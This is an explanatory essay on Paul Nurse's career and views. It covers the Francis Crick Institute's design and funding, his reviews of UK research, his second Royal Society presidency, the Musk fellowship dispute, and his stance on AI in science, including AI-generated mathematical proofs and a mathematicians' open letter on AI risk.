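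Nurse called this sort of criticism "nonsense" and suggested that academics were frightened of a high-quality institute. His better argument was that a strategy built around one fashionable subject, such as stem cells, makes it hard for an institute to move on. That argument supports avoiding a rigid plan, but it doesn't show that glass walls and coffee points raise productivity. A Crick spokeswoman told Times Higher Education that the laboratory design drew on Nurse's experience at Rockefeller. She said the institute planned no specific research on whether its approach worked and would rely on standard measures of productivity and a review every five years.

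A panel of international experts carried out the first of those reviews in autumn 2021. In the Francis Crick Institute's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2022), the chairman, Lord Browne, wrote that the panel had found world-class research and "some areas for further development", which he did not name. The panel also endorsed the institute's revised strategy, according to the institute's *The Crick launches refreshed strategy in fifth anniversary year* (2022). Both accounts of this favourable verdict were published by the institute under review.

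The Crick's scientists published more than 3,300 papers between April 2015 and March 2022, and 538 in 2024/25. By March 2025 it had 13 spin-out companies, which had together raised more than £1 billion. These figures can't settle the argument with Flanagan and Lane, because the Crick inherited two strong institutes and nobody knows what their scientists would have done if they had stayed where they were. Its first Nobel Prize is also hard to credit to the Crick, because Tomas Lindahl won his share of the 2015 chemistry prize before the building was finished, for work he had done long before the Crick existed.

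The Crick's response to the pandemic is a better example of what it did as an institute. In March 2020 it turned part of its building into a coronavirus testing laboratory, which served 18 London hospitals and 186 care homes and had carried out more than 676,000 tests by March 2022. The testing also led to a study with University College London Hospitals that measured how well vaccinated people's antibodies worked against each new variant, and the researchers passed the results to government advisers. Hundreds of Crick staff volunteered at a vaccination centre in the gallery, which gave over 80,000 doses in seven months. The Crick's large building, equipment, skilled staff and closeness to several hospitals evidently helped. It is hard to say how much of this was Nurse's doing, though having no departments presumably meant that fewer people had to be consulted.

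### Twelve years and out

Most new group leaders come to the Crick for their first independent job and can stay for up to twelve years, with a review in the sixth. Nurse told The Independent about the institute's future stars, "We will do everything to get rid of them." The Crick planned to help them find a university post, perhaps shared with the Crick for the last three years, and to let them take their equipment and grants with them.

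Nurse's main answer to the charge that the Crick would drain talent from the rest of Britain was that it would attract scientists from abroad, give them time to settle, and then send them out around the country. He also thought this turnover would keep the institute young enough to change direction.

The recruitment half of this has worked. By early 2022 the Crick had hired 32 early-career group leaders from 15 countries, without offering any of them a permanent job. The second half is still mostly untested. The institute held its first six-year review only in March 2025, for Pontus Skoglund, who studies ancient DNA. The panel judged his programme outstanding, and he can now stay for another six years. It will be the 2030s before anyone can count how many group leaders took jobs elsewhere in the UK and how many went abroad.

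In 2015, Nurse wanted two-thirds of the Crick's group leaders to eventually be early-career scientists on fixed terms. The share was still below that in March 2025, when early-career leaders ran 46 of the institute's 112 groups, permanent senior scientists ran 47, and people on secondment from its three partner universities ran 19. Even excluding the secondees, early-career leaders ran only about half of the groups.

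### Money and London

Kim Nasmyth, a biochemist at Oxford, told Rickett that people were anxious about "a huge, Titanic-like structure" at a time of tight budgets. He thought science depended on being able to close things that didn't work, and that a £700 million laboratory would be very hard to close, whereas a small one is easy. His example of a good small place was Clare Hall in Hertfordshire, which Cancer Research UK was closing to move its scientists to the Crick.

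John Diffley, who ran Clare Hall, was "sad and excited in equal measure". He agreed that small places had advantages, but he had only eight groups, all working on related problems, and nobody to develop new technology, which small laboratories struggle to keep up with. He also pointed out that a mediocre small institute can waste money for years without anyone noticing, whereas everyone would be watching the Crick. Both men have a point, but Nasmyth's question about what happens if the Crick fails never got a convincing answer. John Savill, then head of the MRC, insisted that the funders would withdraw, and also said that failure would be "unconscionable".

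Nurse responded to the complaint about cost by saying he expected the Crick to spend about £130 million a year. The MRC, Cancer Research UK and Wellcome would provide £116 million of this, most of it money that already went to the two old institutes. Competitive grants would bring in only about £14 million. He noted that Oxford's medical division had £300 million of research income.

Ten years later the institute employed an average of 1,659 people. In 2024/25 it received £246.2 million and spent £254.9 million. Core funding was £142.7 million, about 23 per cent more than Nurse had forecast but less than the rise in prices over the decade, so he was right on that point. But research grants brought in £47.0 million, more than three times what he had predicted, and scientists elsewhere might otherwise have won that money. The comparison is rough, since a forecast budget and audited accounts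 don't cover exactly the same things. The Crick was also the largest recipient of Cancer Research UK's grants in 2025/26, with £69.4 million. Cambridge came second with £44.3 million, though the two had received almost the same amount a year earlier, according to Cancer Research UK's *2025/26 annual report and accounts supporting information*.

Objections to the site were as much about fairness as about cost. In 2011 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called the case for St Pancras "not overwhelming". Residents wanted housing there. Andy Westwood, who led a higher education body, told Rickett that many people already thought too much science money went to London, Oxford and Cambridge. Flanagan said Nurse had claimed that such an institute could not be in "the provinces", a claim Flanagan found "patronising and politically inept". Nurse argued that London was practical because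 1,000 of the scientists already worked there. On rents, he thought young researchers would accept a smaller flat to live in a great city, and said the Crick might offer newcomers a year's accommodation.

In July 2022 Boris Johnson, the outgoing prime minister, visited the Crick and announced "another billion pounds" over seven years. Times Higher Education's *No extra money for Crick despite Johnson's 'billion pounds' pledge* (2022) showed that this was largely a renewal. The MRC's share was £406 million, exactly seven times what the Crick had received from the research councils in 2020–21, and the MRC confirmed that it would maintain the institute's activity rather than expand it. Cancer Research UK promised £458 million and Wellcome £137 million.

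The award rises by less than two per cent a year, and inflation soon exceeded that. To save money, the Crick bought less equipment and stopped recruiting early-career group leaders, the people it was supposed to exist for. It also sought other income by building a laboratory in its roof space, finished in 2024, which it lets to companies. Its trading income nearly doubled to £15.4 million. Even so, it ended 2024/25 with a deficit of £8.6 million, though its reserves of £66.3 million were well above its target.

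Edith Heard took over as director of the Francis Crick Institute in 2025, and Nurse kept his laboratory there. Heard had run the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and had done her doctoral research at one of the institutes that became the Crick.

### Two reviews for the government

While the Crick was under construction, ministers asked Nurse to review Britain's seven research councils, the public bodies (the MRC among them) that each fund a group of disciplines. He reported in 2015. He thought the councils generally worked well with their own scientists but were weak in Whitehall, where "they could always be picked off one at a time". They also duplicated one another's administration. He recommended putting them under a single body, which he called Research UK, with a strong board and a leader who could argue for science inside government.

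Ministers accepted the main idea and went further. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which started work in April 2018, brought together the seven research councils, Innovate UK, which supports businesses, and Research England, a new body that funds universities (UK government, *Independent review of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI)*). Critics feared that Innovate UK would lose its identity among the research councils. Nurse told the Lords that his report had been neutral on whether to include it, though he leaned slightly towards doing so because agencies working in neighbouring areas ought to talk to each other. He said it "would be crazy" to turn Innovate UK into the councils' technology transfer company.

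UKRI is the clearest example of a national change that began with Nurse's advice, although ministers and Parliament decided its final form. It is unclear whether it gave science the stronger voice he wanted, and his next review suggests he was not satisfied.

That review, the *Research Development Innovation Landscape Review* (2023), covered every kind of organisation that does research in Britain, from universities to government laboratories. Nurse found "long-standing and serious" problems, and concluded that more of the piecemeal changes governments had tried for decades would not be enough. Among other things, he wanted funders to meet more of the full cost of the research they pay for, and to replace much of their repetitive reporting and auditing with trust. He asked the government to consider his recommendations as a whole rather than choose among them. This makes sense if the problems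 make one another worse, but it also makes the review hard to carry out, because a minister with a limited budget will usually pick the cheapest few recommendations.

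## What does he say about science in public life and about AI?

Nurse's advice to ministers has mostly been about money and organisation, but in interviews he also talks about how scientists should behave outside the laboratory. He told Koelbl that science is "a high calling" because it is the pursuit of truth, including truths that disprove a scientist's favourite idea. He also thinks scientists can be complacent. Many want to be left alone with their experiments, which he says isn't good enough, because research can't continue unless scientists talk to the public and face its objections.

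He applied this to CRISPR, a method of editing genes. He said that medicine can now do things nobody could conceive of thirty or forty years ago, and that people need to discuss early whether to use them. He wanted scientists to be fairly humble in that discussion, since they have no special authority over the social and religious questions, and he accepted that different societies might reach different answers.

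The Independent's *Paul Nurse*, a profile from his first term at the Royal Society, quotes him in its headline as saying "We have to stop mixing science and politics". His complaint is about politicians who decide what counts as evidence based on ideology. He can't have meant that scientists should keep quiet about politics, because he criticises governments and parties freely.

### A second presidency

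In 2024 the Royal Society's council chose Nurse as its preferred candidate to succeed the statistician Adrian Smith as president, and asked the Fellows to accept or reject him. *Royal Society split over re-electing ex-president due to ‘boys’ club’ image* (Davis, 2024) reports that the Fellows were divided. The critics had some grounds for worrying about this image, since every president since 1662 had been a man and the council was proposing to re-elect one of them.

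The Royal Society (2024) announced that 90 per cent had voted for Nurse and 6 per cent against, with 4 per cent abstaining, on the highest turnout in its recent history. Fellows had only one name to vote on, so the result shows that they found him acceptable but not whether they preferred him to anyone else.

Nurse is the second person to serve twice as President of the Royal Society. The first was Sir James Burrow, who held the post briefly in 1768 and again in 1772. In *Paul Nurse elected as President of the Royal Society*, a notice for the Crick community, Jaspal (2024) described Nurse as the first to serve twice since the nineteenth century, but nobody did so in that century. Nurse's second term should last until 2030, because the statutes now limit a president to five years.

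### Money, visas and frightened Americans

Nurse gave interviews to The Times and the BBC at the start of his term in December 2025. In the Times interview, *Top scientist bemoans Britain's 'third-worldish' research hubs* (Blakely, 2025), he said that the buildings and equipment at British universities look "increasingly third-worldish" beside China's new science cities. The British government directly spends about 0.5 per cent of GDP on science, which ranks it roughly in the middle of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

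That figure excludes spending by companies and charities, and Britain still gets a lot for its money. Per head, it produces nearly 60 per cent more academic papers than the United States and six times as many as China, according to a Cambridge report that Blakely cites. But this is a weak answer to Nurse, because today's papers come from laboratories funded years ago.

He used to sound more relaxed about China. During his first term, Scientific American's *Paul Nurse* reported that he thought the rise of China and India would be good for science. The two views are compatible, since a discovery made in China adds to everyone's knowledge but may do little for the British economy.

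Interviewed by the BBC's Ghosh for *Top UK scientist says research visa restrictions endanger economy*, Nurse described Britain's visa requirements for researchers as "shooting yourself in the foot" while countries such as China and Singapore were trying to recruit the same people. A researcher who moves to Britain pays a visa fee and an annual surcharge towards the National Health Service, and must show savings of thousands of pounds before arriving. Supporters of the charges say they help pay for the health service and reflect public concern about immigration.

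Ghosh also interviewed Karl Williams of the Centre for Policy Studies, a centre-right think tank that wants net migration back in the tens of thousands. Williams broadly agreed with Nurse about scientists. Only 323 people had received visas for jobs in natural and social science in the latest quarter, and he accepted that doubling the number would make little difference to the total. But he worried that a government that made an exception for one sector would soon make exceptions for others, and he wanted ministers to decide where to cut numbers before they let more scientists in. His argument is about controlling immigration overall, and it mostly doesn't address Nurse's point about the harm to science.

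Nurse was already making this point in his first term, when he said in *Crick Questions* that Britain had to overcome "the UKIP factor", a reference to the anti-immigration UK Independence Party, if it wanted the best scientists from overseas. He later told Koelbl that Brexit was putting up barriers, and that 70 per cent of the Crick's scientists came from other countries. He was running the Crick both times, so besides defending a principle, he had a direct interest in easier recruitment.

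He was harsher about the United States. "I go often to the US," he told Blakely. "There's no question about it: scientists there are scared." He accused the Trump administration of attacking the independence of funding agencies and of suddenly cancelling research on subjects it disliked, such as climate change. Blakely asked whether this resembled the Soviet Union under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist favoured by Stalin who drove geneticists out of their jobs. Nurse answered that it was "in the same direction", but that Soviet scientists who objected had been executed and America was nowhere near that. He also criticised Reform UK, a right-wing British party, for echoing American statements on climate.

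Nurse had warned about American science before. While he was still President of Rockefeller University, he wrote an article for the journal *Cell* that described biomedical research as "under siege" and accused political leaders of creating an "atmosphere of fear", according to Times Higher Education's *Nurse turns on US as research is 'besieged'*. Much of that article was about budgets that had failed to keep up with inflation. His newer accusations, of cancelled projects and data that researchers are no longer allowed to collect, are more serious. If he is also right that young scientists are now avoiding America and looking to Europe, high visa charges will harm Britain more than they used to.

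### Elon Musk's fellowship

The businessman Elon Musk became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2018. By early 2025 many scientists wanted the Society to act against him. They accused him of spreading misinformation and blamed him for deep cuts to American research, which he had helped bring about as head of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration. Two Fellows resigned over his membership. The Society decided against disciplinary action at an extraordinary meeting in March 2025, on the grounds that judgments that might look political would do "more harm than good".

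Nurse, then president-elect, wrote to Musk suggesting that he resign, but got no reply. The dispute resumed in January 2026 after Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, produced sexualised images of real people, including minors. Nurse told the Financial Times that the images were "a disgrace" but that Musk should keep his fellowship. *Critique of comments by the President of the Royal Society on the Musk Affair* (2026), a blog post on Occam's Typewriter by the structural biologist Stephen Curry, reproduces part of the interview and argues against Nurse's comments.

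Nurse thinks the Society elects people for their science and should expel them only if the science turns out to be "faulty or fraudulent or highly defective". He was happy for scientists to criticise Musk in public, but thought it naive to expel him for being a bad person. He said that plenty of bad people have advanced science. Pointing to a portrait of Isaac Newton, a former President of the Society, he said, "He was a very nasty piece of work, yet we revere him."

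Newton is a poor comparison, because the Society can admire his physics without having to keep a current Fellow who breaks its rules. Curry quotes the opening of its code of conduct, which makes fellowship "a privilege predicated on adherence to particular standards of conduct". The code also warns Fellows that what they say in a personal capacity can affect the Society's reputation. Nurse may think the code is too strict, but it doesn't say that Fellows should be expelled only for bad science.

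His better argument is that punishing Musk for cutting research budgets would set a precedent, and the Society might then have to punish Patrick Vallance, a Fellow who is now Britain's science minister, if he oversaw cuts. Curry replied that elected governments may set whatever budgets they like, and that he objected to cuts made chaotically and ideologically, without regard to evidence. The distinction is reasonable, but the Society would still have to decide which cuts were ideological, and Nurse wants to keep it out of such decisions.

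Curry's most telling complaint is that the Society has never explained why it thinks Musk has not breached the code. It could have done so without expelling anybody. Its silence is odder because Nurse suggested in his letter that Musk resign, which he presumably wouldn't have done if he had seen nothing wrong with Musk staying.

### AI in a yeast laboratory

Nurse has argued for years that biology needs ideas as well as data, including in his book *What Is Life?* (2020) and a 2021 essay for *Nature*. He takes a similar view of AI. Stagetext's *The Future of Science with AI* lists a public discussion at the Royal Society on 26 May 2026 between Nurse, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Alison Noble. Noble works on AI for ultrasound imaging and chaired the Society's 2024 report on AI in science.

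Nurse and Hassabis have known each other since Hassabis was at Cambridge or had just left. They talked about Hassabis doing a PhD, but he wanted to start a games company. In *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026), a recording of the event, Hassabis calls Nurse his mentor in biology. Nurse is also an adviser to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis co-founded and runs, so he is not a neutral judge of this work.

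Nurse said machine learning had cut the time his laboratory took to analyse microscope images from days to minutes. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, let his group test hypotheses quickly. He was less impressed by language models for surveying the literature. He said they gave him a start, but the results were boring.

Nurse next wants AI to help at every stage of an investigation, in a connected loop. The obstacle is data. Hassabis said that DeepMind's methods suit problems with a huge number of possible answers, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator to supply it. Protein folding met all three conditions. Nurse pointed out that biologists collect many different kinds of data in no uniform way, and that somebody has to find ways to combine them before AI can make much sense of a whole cell.

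Hassabis said that he and Nurse had been discussing a virtual cell, a computer simulation of a living one, for thirty years. Nurse admitted that they hadn't got very far but expected that they soon would. He sees the purpose of the work as understanding life, beginning with the cell, which is close to the reason he gave for studying cell division.

He was also keen for robots to take over the bench work. Most laboratory research consists of moving small volumes of liquid about, which he finds enormously boring. The chair, Adam Smith, suggested that pipetting can be a good time to think. Nurse agreed that he had found time to think at his microscope in the 1970s, but said that scientists now spend that time keeping complicated equipment working. If robots did the bench work, scientists might have time to think again.

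### Can a language model be creative?

Nurse told the audience that language models are not creative. He thought they might push a scientist in a useful direction, but that a human mind has to stay involved. He is excited by the prospect of people and machines producing creative ideas together. Hassabis largely agreed, saying that choosing the right question is much harder than answering it and that current AI systems couldn't make that choice.

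A little over four months later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results produced by AI. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. The conjecture concerns problems that computers can usually solve only approximately, such as finding the best way to split a network in two. It implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard, so in practice nobody should expect to find a fast way to do it.

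Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as her husband had known her. He published her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She thought the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. But she found "a completely new bizarre code" in it, a way of encoding information so that a few spot checks reveal errors. She wrote that it was "some alien craziness" rather than either of the codes she would have expected.

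By November she understood enough of it to give a three-hour talk. According to Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, she explained where earlier attempts had got stuck and how the new code, which branches like a tree, gets around the limits of the codes used before.

If a mathematician had come up with that code, people would call it creative. So Nurse's statement is wrong as a general claim about AI, at least in mathematics. It might still fairly describe what he gets when he asks a chatbot about yeast. A computer can check a proof, as one did here, but a new idea in biology usually has to be tested by experiment. Khot also posed the question himself, so the proof doesn't show that AI can choose a good problem. Moshkovitz imagined a possible future that would be "heavenly" for mathematicians with their own creative ideas, which AI could help them check and carry out.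 Nurse hopes for something similar in biology.

### The mathematicians' letter

On 16 September 2026, three weeks before OpenAI released those results, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society wrote to Nurse about the dangers of AI. In *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* they expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of its development and what this meant for humanity. They said none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies.

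They mentioned this because people often suspect that talk of catastrophe is hype from the companies. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, the Oxford mathematician Ben Green (2026) argued that mathematicians could see the speed of progress independently and should say so loudly. His post appeared on Terence Tao's blog. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry.

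The signatories wrote that in three months the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had gone from about the level of a strong student to solving several open questions at the forefront of mathematical research. One of their examples was an OpenAI result connected with the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Kovalenko (2026) sets out the rest of their argument in a Ukrainian summary, *Mathematicians speak of an extraordinary threat from AI*. The signatories thought that AI might well surpass human mathematicians fairly soon. They expected similarly fast progress in cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents and disinformation, so they thought it wrong to dismiss warnings about these as exaggerated. They argued that if society waited until the danger was obvious to everyone, it would be too late to respond.

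They asked the Society to declare publicly that this was an emergency and to use its authority to persuade the government and the media. They did not propose a particular law or a moratorium.

The signatories were well placed to judge progress in mathematics, and the results of 6 October supported their assessment. Their inference from mathematics to other fields is weaker. An AI system can do mathematics without a laboratory and test its proofs by computer, whereas making a biological weapon also takes materials and practical skill. The comparison works better for cyberattacks, which need only computers. But the signatories argued that the risk was already large enough to act on, without claiming to know what would happen, so uncertainty about weapons doesn't defeat their argument.

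The Society had already acknowledged the risk in milder terms. *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit* (Academy of Medical Sciences, 2023), which it issued with three other British academies, called for systems to deal with the immediate effects of AI and "longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". Adrian Smith was President at the time, so the statement is not evidence of Nurse's own opinion.

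The organisers invited other mathematicians to sign on a separate page, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). The total had reached almost 200 by the next day, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). In November, Luckhurst reported in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (2026) that another 500 mathematicians had endorsed the original letter.

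On 29 October the Society hosted a conference called "Mathematics in the age of AI". About 300 people attended at its London headquarters and another 700 took part online. The signatories had asked for a declaration, and Luckhurst doubted that a conference was the response they had in mind. But Green convened it with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, so it would be unfair to say the Society was simply dismissing the mathematicians' request. The conveners wanted to find a "constructive path", and the programme included technical talks on recent number theory as well as discussion of AI.

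There is no known public reply from Nurse to the letter. He told Koelbl that people should discuss powerful new techniques early, which is similar to the mathematicians' argument about timing, but he was talking about gene editing. It is not clear from either the letter or the conference whether he thinks AI is an emergency.
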